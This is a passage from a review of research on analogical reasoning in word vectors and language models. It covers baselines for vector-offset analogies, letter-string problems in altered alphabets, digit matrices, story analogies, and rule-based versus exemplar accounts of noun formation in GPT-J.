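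Plurals were the extreme case. The full method beat the baselines on every relation, and with one set of vectors it averaged 60%, compared with about 31% for ignore-a and 24% for only-b. So the offset carries some information about relations, but the raw score greatly overstates how much. Comparing against the baselines also changed which vectors looked best. The set with the lowest overall score, 53%, had the largest lead over only-b, at 42 points, compared with 36 and 33 for the other two.

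Linzen also ran each analogy in reverse, which uses the same offset with its sign changed. If the vectors encoded the relation as a consistent offset, accuracy should have stayed the same, but it fell by 11 points on average. For American cities and their states, it fell from 69% to 17%, perhaps because many cities share one state. But it also fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals, where each country has only one capital. Across relations, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes in only-b's accuracy.

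Without the rule against repeating a given word, the nearest word was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) attributes this to the offsets, which aren't similar enough between pairs with the same relation to move the result from b to the right answer. Linzen grants that a sensible person would also rule out the three given words. But if a programmer builds that rule into the solver, the solver's success is poor evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

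### Forty relations instead of fourteen

The Google set also made the method look more general than it was. More than half of its semantic questions concern countries and their capitals. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). Its 40 relations, each with 50 word pairs, are divided equally among inflection (student : students), word formation (life : lifeless), dictionary relations such as synonymy, and facts about the world. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS.

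Accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on the relation. With vectors built from word counts, the method solved 71% of regular plurals and 77% of capitals, but none of the questions on nouns with -less or on animals and their shelters (fox : den). A typical error was to answer cherry : red :: potato : ? with "potatoes". The method isn't allowed to repeat "potato", so it gives the next nearest word.

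Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that accuracy on BATS fell as the distance between b and the right answer grew. This helps explain why the method solved 59% of inflection questions but only 8% of those on word formation, since "happiness" appears near different words than "happy" does. They also point out that the ban on given words can exclude the right answer, as in snow : white :: sugar : ?, where the answer is "white".

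Their most telling example holds the question fixed and changes only the pair that illustrates the relation. The right answer is always "remarry":

| First pair | Answer for "marry" |
|---|---|
| acquire : reacquire | fiancée |
| tell : retell | betrothed |
| engage : reengage | eloped |
| appear : reappear | marries |
| adjust : readjust | marrying |
| apply : reapply | remarry |

Of ten such pairs, only the last one worked. A solver with a rule for re- would give the same answer every time.

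A low BATS score may mean only that subtraction is a poor way to get a relation out of the vectors, which may still contain it. Rogers and colleagues also tried a method that learns from many examples what kind of word the answer should be, then picks the word of that kind nearest to b. It did considerably better than the offset, though it too found answers more easily when they were near b. Some questions also have no single right answer. For "trout is to river as lion is to what?", Rogers and colleagues note that people might reasonably say den, savanna or zoo.

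### Examination questions

College entrance tests in the United States used to include a harder kind of analogy, in which the candidate sees one pair of words and chooses another pair with the most similar relation. For "word : language", the right choice is "note : music". "Week : year" is a weaker match, even though a year consists of weeks.

Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV*, gave such questions to pretrained language models without further training. They put each option into a sentence, such as "word is to language as note is to music", and picked the option whose sentence the model found most probable, after correcting for how probable the option's words were anyway. They used 374 problems, mostly from the SAT entrance test, and two sets from an educational website (Unit 2 and Unit 4). They also turned the Google set and BATS into multiple-choice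 questions. These are the percentages correct, with the scoring settings tuned on a held-back tenth of each set for the language models:

| System | SAT | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Google | BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.8 | 44.7 | 41.2 | 88.8 | 67.9 |
| GPT-2 | 56.7 | 50.9 | 49.5 | 95.2 | 81.2 |
| RoBERTa | 53.4 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 93.6 | 78.4 |
| GloVe word vectors | 47.8 | 46.5 | 39.8 | 96.0 | 68.7 |
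| Association within the option | 23.3 | 32.9 | 39.1 | 57.4 | 42.7 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

On the SAT problems, BERT did worse than GloVe, which cannot process sentences. GPT-2 did better, but only after tuning; with the default settings it scored 35.9%. GPT-3, a much larger model, scored 53.7% on the full SAT set without examples and 65.2% with a few. A 2005 method based on corpus statistics scored 56.4%. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that college applicants averaged 57%.

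The association row is a partial-input baseline, a solver that sees only part of the problem. It never looks at the question. It picks the option whose two words occur together most often relative to their frequencies, and on the Google set this is enough for 57.4%. Ushio and colleagues then hid one word of every option from BERT and RoBERTa:

| Model and test | Whole options | First word hidden | Second word hidden |
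|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Google | 88.8 | 72.0 | 64.2 |
| BERT, BATS | 67.9 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| RoBERTa, Google | 93.6 | 60.6 | 55.8 |
| RoBERTa, BATS | 78.4 | 54.5 | 64.2 |
| RoBERTa, Unit 2 | 58.3 | 37.7 | 37.3 |

BERT lost only about five points on BATS when half of each option was missing. A one-word option contains no relation to compare with the one in the question, so most of BERT's score on BATS need not reflect such a comparison.

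The way the researchers built the wrong options partly explains this. For Paris : France, the wrong options were pairs like Rome : Oslo, Germany : Canada and Argentina : peso. Suppose the right option is Tokyo : Japan. With the first word of each pair hidden, the solver sees Japan, Oslo, Canada and peso. Knowing only that the second word should be a country, it can discard Oslo and peso and guess correctly between Japan and Canada half the time.

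### What newer models do

Old examination sets are a weak test of current models because the questions and answers have circulated for decades. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) instead had six models complete 846 open-ended analogies that people had completed in an earlier study. The models included the reasoning models GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. New participants rated how well the completions preserved the relation on a seven-point scale.

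Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people, by between 0.08 and 0.18 points, mostly because some human answers were weak. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers from models and people, no model scored higher than people, and two scored slightly lower.

Another test compared how well the offset and similarity to b alone predicted the answers. Each rule ranked about 2.2 million words for every problem. The offset rule placed 86% of the models' answers in the top 0.1% of its ranking, and similarity to b placed 89%. For people's answers, the figures were 78% and 84%. On this measure, both models and people seem to follow Linzen's simplest baseline, similarity to b.

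The ratings, however, suggest that the models were not relying on similarity alone. Their lead over people was larger on problems where their answers fitted the offset better, and slightly smaller where their answers were more similar to b. Liu and colleagues suggest that similarity predicts so many answers because good answers usually have both properties. "Queen", for example, stands in the right relation to "king" and also resembles it. They do not conclude that the models compute offsets, and they found little sign of it in the models' internal vectors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports more success with arithmetic on internal vectors. For analogies where the third word alone never evokes the right word, the combined vector still does so in 77–82% of descriptions.

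### Controls for later tests

That last comparison is Linzen's only-b baseline applied to a large model. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses partial inputs to filter test items. For "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", the model is also given "1984 is to" and a version without "Jane Austen". If it outputs "George Orwell" for either one, the item is discarded. The paper also discards items where the model hasn't learned who wrote the two books, so that missing facts can't explain an error.

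Their filter lacks Linzen's ignore-a baseline. A model given only "Jane Austen" and "1984" might well use Austen's name as a cue that the answer is a novelist and produce "Orwell", without connecting Austen with *Persuasion*. A test of relations should remove each part of the first pair separately.

The second control is to make the wrong options as similar to the question as the right one. The SAT's writers did this by hand, so the association baseline scores barely above guessing on their questions, compared with more than twice the guessing rate on the automatically built Google options. Lee and colleagues apply the same principle to stories. The model must choose a story with the same underlying structure as the original over one that shares its nouns, and must do so with the options in both orders.

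Without such matching, overall similarity can often identify the right answer, even when the items are whole stories. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that choosing the story whose BERT vector was closer to the original's gave the right answer on 78% of 18 problems, compared with 84.7% for people. But the problems people found easy were not the ones where the vectors favoured the right story most clearly (correlation −0.03), so the similar scores came from quite different patterns of success. Smaller current models also remain sensitive to similarity. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families score 52.3% on an analogy task when the distracting items have low similarity and 21.0% when they have high similarity.

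## Letter-string analogies in familiar and altered alphabets

Many word analogies can be solved using similarity of meaning, but letter-string analogies can't, because letters don't mean anything. In a typical problem, "abc" changes to "abd" and the task is to change "ijk" in the same way. Most people answer "ijl". But the alphabet appears in the same order many times in every language model's training data, so a model might continue a familiar sequence without working out how the strings are related. Since 2023, researchers have tested for this by changing the alphabet.

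### Copycat problems

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogy problems in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying analogy. He and Melanie Mitchell developed a program called Copycat to solve them.

These problems have no single correct answer. If "abc" changes to "abd", "ijk" could change to "ijl", but "ijd" is also defensible because the rule could be to replace the last letter with "d". Testers mark "ijl" as correct because most people prefer it. They call "ijd" a literal answer because it copies a particular letter rather than the relation between two letters.

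Most of the experiments use six kinds of change:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Replace the last letter with its successor | a b c d → a b c e |
| Replace the first letter with its predecessor | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a redundant letter | a b b c d → a b c d |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort the letters | a d c b e → a b c d e |

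Take the successor problem "a b c d" → "a b c e", with "i j k l" as the string to change. The first three letters of the example stay the same, and "d" becomes the next letter, "e". Doing the same to "i j k l" gives "i j k m". Now suppose the alphabet runs in this order:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The example is "x y l k" → "x y l w", and the string to change is "t n j r". In this alphabet "w" comes right after "k", so the change is again from a letter to its successor. The letter after "r" is "q", and the answer is "t n j q". Three ways of solving the problem now give three different answers:

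| Method | Usual alphabet: i j k l | Reordered alphabet: t n j r |
|---|---|---|
| Take the next letter in the given alphabet | i j k m | t n j q |
| Take the next letter in the usual alphabet | i j k m | t n j s |
| Copy the new letter from the example | i j k e | t n j w |

The reordered problem is a counterfactual variant, an idea borrowed from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). A solver with a general procedure should do about as well with either alphabet, while one that relies on the familiar sequence should do worse with the reordered one.

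### GPT-3 and the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on letter-string analogies in the normal alphabet. They tested text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, and gave it no solved examples. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had solved half the problems, GPT-3 would have solved about 64%.

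Most of that lead came from the simplest problems, where the two starting strings differ only in their letters. Harder problems require one or more generalisations. The solver may have to treat "i i j j k k l l" as four groups, work with the reversed string "l k j i", or ignore the extra letters in "i x j x k x l x". Each added generalisation roughly halved GPT-3's odds of success and cut the students' odds by about a third. The same kinds of problem tended to be hard for both (correlation 0.70). GPT-3 could also apply the idea of a successor in letters to words, as in "a b c" → "a b d" and "cold cool warm" → "cold cool hot", though it did better on some kinds of change than others.

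Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without training on the task. Their evidence covered more than letter strings, but other researchers challenged the letter-string results first.

### Changing the alphabet

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that web pages discuss Copycat problems, so GPT-3's training data may have included similar ones. They changed the problems by using the reordered alphabet shown above and widening the gap between letters from one place to two, so that "a b c d" became "a b c f". They tested the same version of GPT-3 and 121 students at the University of Washington.

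With both changes, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six categories, while the students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 still did well only at removing a redundant letter and sorting. Hodel and West point out that these two tasks require only deleting or rearranging letters already in the string. The other four require finding a new letter in the alphabet.

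The wider gap lowered GPT-3's accuracy in most categories even in the normal alphabet, so the unfamiliar order wasn't the only difficulty. To check whether GPT-3 could handle a reordered alphabet, Hodel and West also gave it problems with the new order and the original gap. It kept at least 30% of its original accuracy in every category except predecessor, and they counted this as passing. This standard is lenient, because a model could lose two-thirds of its accuracy and still meet it.

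In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) kept the original gap between letters but changed the alphabet, either by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or by replacing it with lists of symbols. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alongside 136 people recruited online. People's accuracy stayed fairly constant across the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell when letters moved and fell sharply again with symbols. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 70B as the alphabet became less familiar.

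Unlike Webb and colleagues, Lewis and Mitchell found that the GPT models generally did worse than people even in the normal alphabet. The models' scores were roughly the same in both studies, but the people Lewis and Mitchell recruited online did better than the Los Angeles students Webb and colleagues tested. So whether GPT-3 counts as "above human level" depends partly on which people it is compared with.

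A longer paper, Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), added problems that require generalisations. These are the percentages correct, averaged over the normal and altered alphabets:

| Generalisations required | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
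| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

GPT-3's score in the second row is flattering, because it leaves out the symbol alphabets. Nobody attempted symbols with two or three generalisations.

The human advantage is large only in the first row. People also did much worse when a problem combined symbols with one generalisation, so their robustness has limits too. On the hardest problems, everyone scored poorly whatever the alphabet, so those scores provide little evidence about robustness.

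GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes mistakenly used the normal alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which would be expected if they were habitually continuing the familiar sequence. Very few people made this mistake. In a sample of wrong answers, 39% of people's followed a different rule that also fitted the example, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

### Comprehension checks

A model might fail a reordered problem because it hasn't understood that the alphabet has changed. Lewis and Mitchell therefore gave the models an altered alphabet and simply asked which letter came after or before a given one. These are the percentages correct for pairs in which at least one letter had moved, and for symbols:

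| Model | Next letter | Previous letter | Next symbol | Previous symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 82 | not tested | 100 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 75 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4 could almost always name a letter's neighbours in the new order, so its trouble with the analogies can't come from ignoring the new alphabet or from being unable to identify which letter comes next in it.

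However, the check covers only part of what an analogy requires, because it states the relation and the solver only has to supply the letter. In an analogy, the solver sees "k" become "w" and must first recognise that "w" is the next letter after "k" in the altered alphabet.

### The counting explanation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, and published a revised version in 2025. They argue that a solver who doesn't know an alphabet by heart has to find each letter's position in the list and compare positions. This takes precise counting, which language models are known to do badly. GPT-4's failures might therefore come from poor counting, which would make them weak evidence about its grasp of analogies.

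If so, GPT-4 should recover once something else does the counting. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. One problem used the reordered alphabet above and a gap of two places:

q a h v → q a h m; k w b f → ?

GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position. With positions numbered from zero, the letters of "q a h v" are at 12, 13, 14 and 15, and those of "q a h m" are at 12, 13, 14 and 17. GPT-4 identified the only change as an increase of two in the last number. The last letter of "k w b f" is at position 6, so the answer must end with the letter at position 8, which is "t". GPT-4 correctly answered "k w b t". The prompt hadn't mentioned code, positions or gaps.

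In the 2025 version, GPT-4 without code solved 21.7% of the problems. With code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of people recruited online. When Webb and colleagues told the code-writing version not to use code, it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from using code. GPT-4 did somewhat better when it could reason in writing before answering, but it still scored well below both people and GPT-4 with code. Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, for letters up to two places apart, and it answered correctly only 10.8% of the time.

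The error counts in the 2024 version imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems with a gap of one place and 30 of 60 with a gap of two. It did about as well with a second, newly made alphabet, so it probably hadn't memorised the published problems. It got nine of the ten sequence-extension problems with a gap of two wrong. In those nine, it assumed a gap of one instead of using code to measure it. It used code on the tenth and got the answer right.

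The same experiment complicates Hodel and West's result. People in the 2024 version did clearly worse with the wider gap than with the original one, whereas the Washington students did about equally well with both. The wider gap may therefore make the problems harder for people as well as for a model that depends on familiar sequences.

### Does counting rescue the claim?

Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that these problems require counting, because a solver can see that "w" follows "k" without knowing that "k" is the fourth letter. They say that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of the letter-string problems, so a solution that converts letters to numbers and subtracts misses the point of the test. They also note that code helped much less with some kinds of problem. According to the error counts in the 2024 version, GPT-4 with code solved none of the 20 "fix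 the sequence" problems and 6 of the 20 sorting problems.

Many of those errors followed a simpler rule that also fits the example. In one sorting problem, "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w". This sorts the letters alphabetically, but it also swaps the second and fourth. Applied to "h r q a j", sorting gives "j r q a h" and swapping gives "h a q r j". Webb and colleagues regard such errors as human-like, because 38% of GPT-4's errors in the 2025 version were of this kind, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people. But swapping positions is a less abstract rule than sorting and requires no knowledge of the alphabet.

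Webb and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 usually explained its correct answers accurately. These explanations are useful evidence because a model can reach the right answer using the wrong rule. On grid puzzles, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) found that the best models' stated rules often relied on surface shortcuts.

The code experiment refutes the strongest form of the sceptical view, that GPT-4 can solve letter-string problems only by recalling similar ones. GPT-4's own method was to convert an unfamiliar alphabet into numbers, find the relation between the numbers and apply it to a new string. It could hardly have copied all of that from its training data.

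The experiment is weaker evidence that GPT-4 can reason with a new ordering as easily as with a known one. GPT-4's code replaced the new alphabet with whole numbers, which may be the most familiar ordering of all. Webb and colleagues accept this and reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them in familiar terms. That is a fair defence of GPT-4 together with its code, but it does not change the score of 21.7% for GPT-4 alone.

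Together, the two teams' checks suggest a more specific weakness. GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter, but it could rarely tell how far apart two nearby letters were. The first task can be done by finding a letter in the prompt and copying whatever follows it. The second requires identifying a relation that the prompt never states. Solving an analogy requires this too, because the solver has to find the relation in the example before applying it elsewhere. Webb and colleagues are right that the altered alphabets mostly test something else if finding the relation is only a preliminary to analogy. But Gentner's account of matching by relations seems to treat it as part of analogy, in which case GPT-4 without code lacked part of the ability. The reply therefore shifts the dispute to what an analogy includes, which more accuracy scores won't settle.

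### Children and later models

Children offer another way to test whether the problems demand special skill at counting. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, a team that included Mitchell, gave short letter strings to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. The same five problems appeared in the usual alphabet, in Greek letters and in an invented list of symbols. These are the percentages correct:

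| Solver | Usual alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models beat the children in the usual alphabet, but with symbols all four did worse than the children. Much of the procedure favoured the models. Stevenson and colleagues reported results for the best of five prompt wordings, gave the models a solved example that people didn't get, and spelled out the names of the Greek letters for them. But they limited each answer to ten tokens, too few for written reasoning.

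The researchers then checked whether the models could name letters one or two places before or after a given letter. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, so not knowing a letter's neighbours can't explain why its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. Llama 3.1 405B did badly with symbols on both tasks, so it may have lacked the basic knowledge that the analogies require. The same drop in accuracy can have different causes in different models, and distinguishing them requires a separate check.

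Another experiment tested each rule separately. All four models could repeat letters or symbols in any alphabet. With symbols, they had trouble moving back one place or forward two, though some could move forward one. Repeating an item requires no knowledge of the order, so the difficulty came from the new ordering rather than the unfamiliar symbols.

The difference between forwards and backwards is hard to explain by counting alone, since subtracting one from a position should be no harder than adding one. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that training to predict the next word makes "next" easier than "previous". The asymmetry also appears in the normal alphabet, where the models don't have to use a new order. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, on problems such as "a b c" → "a b d" and "b c d" →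 "a c d". With two solved examples, both largely mastered successors but had more trouble with predecessors. On predecessor problems, the Gemma model was right 23.6% of the time on the letter that had to change and 100% of the time on the last letter, which it only had to copy.

The models in these comparisons with people range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and none is a reasoning model. Lewis and Mitchell excluded reasoning models because the claim they were testing concerned simple prompts with no examples. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the models of 2025 and 2026. A model that can number the letters in its written reasoning, or run code as GPT-4 did, could avoid the difficulty that Webb and colleagues identified. Success would show that such a model can handle a new alphabet with these aids, but not that the new order is as easy for it to use as the old one.

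### Moving the blank in a matrix

Webb and colleagues had also invented digit matrices, a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of shapes. In a simple example, the numbers rise by one along each row, and the missing number is 6:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | ? |

Other matrices repeat a digit, rearrange the same three digits in every row, or combine two cells to make a third. GPT-3's odds of producing the right answer were 1.88 times those of 40 students. Webb and colleagues considered this their strongest evidence, because they had created the problems themselves, so GPT-3 couldn't have seen them in training.

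In their longer paper, Lewis and Mitchell made two changes to the matrices. In one version they put the blank in a random cell instead of always at the bottom right. In the other they replaced the digits with symbols. They tested 300 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since GPT-3 was no longer available. These are the percentages correct:

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
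| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Both models beat people on the original matrices, but their scores fell by about 33 points when the blank moved. When asked where the blank was in a simple matrix, GPT-4 answered correctly nine times out of nine, so it hadn't simply overlooked the blank. GPT-3.5 answered correctly six times out of nine.

Poor counting is an unlikely explanation because the rules and digits stayed the same. A better explanation may be that a model can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. When the blank is in an earlier cell, the model has to use numbers that come after it. Even newly invented problems can have a familiar format, so a model may be able to solve them without a general rule.

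Using symbols made almost no difference to performance on the matrices, although it had badly hurt performance on letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out matrices with rising or falling numbers because symbols have no natural order. The rules in the remaining matrices depend on which items are the same and which are different. The result fits Stevenson and colleagues' finding that models could repeat unfamiliar symbols but had trouble using them in a new order.

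### Reordering and rewording stories

The story problems come from a 1993 study by Gentner and others. Each has a source story and two candidate stories, which share characters and objects but differ in causal structure. The solver chooses the candidate whose causal structure matches the source. In one source story, a mule called Julius wants to find out whether some pears are rotten but can't reach them. In the right candidate, a girl called Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. In the wrong one, she wants the records, can't afford them, and tells herself that they're probably boring.

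On these stories, students clearly outperformed GPT-3 in Webb and colleagues' original study, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3. But when Lewis and Mitchell looked at the published data, they noticed that GPT-4 had chosen correctly in 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first and in only 11 of 18 when it came second. They repeated the test with GPT-4 and with 240 people:

| Solver | Right story first | Right story second |
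|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18 of 18 (100%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| People | 292 of 373 (78%) | 272 of 347 (78%) |

GPT-4's overall accuracy was 86%, higher than people's. However, the order of the options, which is irrelevant to the stories, affected GPT-4's answers but not people's. Averaging the results over both orders would have hidden this effect.

Lewis and Mitchell also saw that the correct story often followed the source story sentence by sentence, while the incorrect one didn't. For example, "He thought to himself, 'These pears seem to be rotten'" closely matches Cindy's thoughts about the records. A solver could use this resemblance to choose the correct story without comparing causes. Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories to remove the resemblance but kept the causal structure. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's from 78% to 70%. GPT-4's larger drop was five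 answers out of 36, too few to show that it was more sensitive to the wording than people were. The fall in people's scores suggests that a surface cue in the original stories had helped them too.

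## Word formation with invented words: rule or similarity to stored examples

Altering the alphabet can reveal that a solver depends on a familiar sequence, but not whether a successful solver applies a rule or uses exemplar analogy, which means relying on similar stored examples. Word formation tests can distinguish between these two if the pattern is irregular enough.

Invented adjectives in -ish, such as "friquish", are too regular to show whether a model follows a rule or relies on similar stored words, because both would give a noun in -ness. The Pile, the text collection used to train the language model GPT-J, contains 1,502 different nouns that add -ness to an adjective in -ish and none that add -ity. Adjectives in -ive take both endings, with 4,508 nouns like "sensitivity" and 2,438 like "manipulativeness" in the Pile. A rule and a comparison with similar words can therefore give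 different nouns for an invented adjective such as "pepulative".

### The past-tense debate

The dispute predates large language models. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a neural network that learned English past tenses, and argued that a mechanism with no explicit rules can produce rule-like behaviour. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that speakers have two mechanisms. According to *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* (Prasada and Pinker, 1993), speakers store irregular pairs such as "sing" and "sang" in a memory that supports analogy, while a default process adds the regular ending to any verb, whatever it sounds like.

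Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, proposed a third view, in which speakers form past tenses using many rules of varying reliability and no analogy. The purely analogical model they built for comparison missed patterns that need an abstract description, and it sometimes gave implausible answers because a single verb closely resembled the invented one.

### A rule learner and an exemplar learner

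Albright and Hayes's program, the Minimal Generalization Learner, starts by treating every verb as its own rule and then merges rules that have something in common. From "ring/rang" and "stink/stank" it derives a rule that changes the vowel before certain nasal sounds, and "swim/swam" widens that rule. Each rule gets a score:

confidence = verbs for which the rule gives the right form / verbs to which the rule could apply

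"Think" and "blink" lower the score of the "rang" rule, because the rule could apply to them but gives the wrong form. A correction also lowers the scores of rules that rest on few verbs. For a new verb, the program uses the most reliable rule that fits.

The exemplar learner, called the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. It compares a new word with all the relevant words in its store. Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020) give the details in the *Supplementary Information* to a study of past tenses. The distance d between two words is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, and swapping one sound for a similar one costs less than a full change. Similarity falls exponentially with distance:

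similarity(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j) / s)

The number s controls how quickly similarity falls. When it is small, only the closest words matter. The vote for a pattern is the summed similarity of the words that follow it, as a share of the total:

vote for pattern C = (sum of similarity(i, j) over words j that follow C) / (sum of similarity(i, k) over all stored words k)

Rácz and colleagues use the invented verb "splive" as an example. The rule that gives "splived" is right for 698 of the 712 verbs it could apply to. The rule that gives "splove" is right for three (drive, strive and dive) and wrong for five, including "arrive" and "thrive". Weighing the two rules gives "splived" a score of 0.73. The exemplar learner compares "splive" with 1,301 regular verbs and only 14 irregular ones, but it gives "splived" a score of 0.57 because a few of the irregular verbs are so similar to "splive".

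Both learners can count either word types or word tokens. A type is a distinct word, which counts once however common it is, and a token is a single occurrence. The choice can reverse a vote. In this example for "pepulative", the counts for the two nouns from "manipulative" are real, and the other numbers are invented:

| Stored noun | Distance / s | Occurrences | Vote by types | Vote by tokens |
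|---|---|---|---|---|
| manipulativeness | 1 | 1,544 | 0.368 | 568 |
| manipulativity | 1 | 26 | 0.368 | 10 |
| cumulativity | 2 | 1,000 | 0.135 | 135 |

Counting types, -ity wins with 58% of the vote. Counting tokens, -ness wins with 80%, almost entirely because "manipulativeness" is common.

Neither learner is clearly better at predicting human choices. In an earlier experiment, *Rules, Analogy, and Social Factors codetermine past-tense formation patterns in English*, Rácz and colleagues had about 100 people choose past tenses for 316 invented verbs. The exemplar learner's predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with people's choices, and the rule learner's 0.39, whereas Albright and Hayes had found that the rule learner did better. But adding the rule learner's predictions to the exemplar learner's improved accuracy, and the rule learner did better on invented verbs resembling "drive". For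 example, people tended to choose "quined" over "quone" as the past tense of "quine". Only "shine/shone" supports "quone", while "line", "mine" and "whine" are all regular.

### GPT-J and 200 invented adjectives

Hofmann and colleagues compared the same two learners with a language model, GPT-J. They trained both learners on the adjectives and nouns in the Pile, the text GPT-J was trained on, so that all three had the same evidence. They then gave all three the invented adjectives, 50 per ending. For each adjective, they compared the probabilities GPT-J assigned to the noun in -ity and the noun in -ness. They used 12 prompts, such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun", and averaged the results.

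The table shows how often each learner chose the same noun as GPT-J, in per cent:

| Ending | Nouns in the Pile (-ity / -ness) | Rules, by types | Rules, by tokens | Exemplars, by types | Exemplars, by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

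The first two rows don't distinguish the learners, since all four versions always chose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish. In the last two rows, the exemplar learner that counts tokens came closest to GPT-J. For example, the rule learner's most reliable rule for "pepulative" puts -ity after -tive. Adjectives in -lative also form more nouns in -ity (88) than in -ness (27). But several of the adjectives most similar to "pepulative" have frequently used nouns in -ness, so the exemplar learner chose "pepulativeness" when it counted tokens. GPT-J also chose "pepulativeness".

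Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy and that their findings refute a rule-based account. The match rates alone support a weaker conclusion. For -ive, the exemplar learner that counts tokens matched GPT-J best, but its lead of 2.6 points over the rule learner that counts tokens is not statistically significant. For -ous, it led the better rule learner by a statistically significant 4.6 points. The exemplar learner that counts types had the lowest match rate on both endings, so exemplars had an advantage only when combined with token counts. Even the best learner's predictions differed from GPT-J's on about 30% of adjectives, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

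### The evidence from word frequency

Hofmann and colleagues then tested GPT-J on real words, because it might still use a rule for regular endings and analogy for the rest, as Pinker and Prince proposed for people. The test used 48,995 adjectives from the Pile with ten different endings. GPT-J preferred the noun that was more frequent in the Pile 89.5% of the time. Even for -ive and -ous, where the ending alone does not predict the noun well, it did so 84.2% and 78.8% of the time. GPT-J must therefore have learned a good deal about individual nouns.

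For the next test, they took adjectives for which only one of the two possible nouns occurs in the Pile and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred it:

confidence = log P(noun that occurs) − log P(noun that doesn't)

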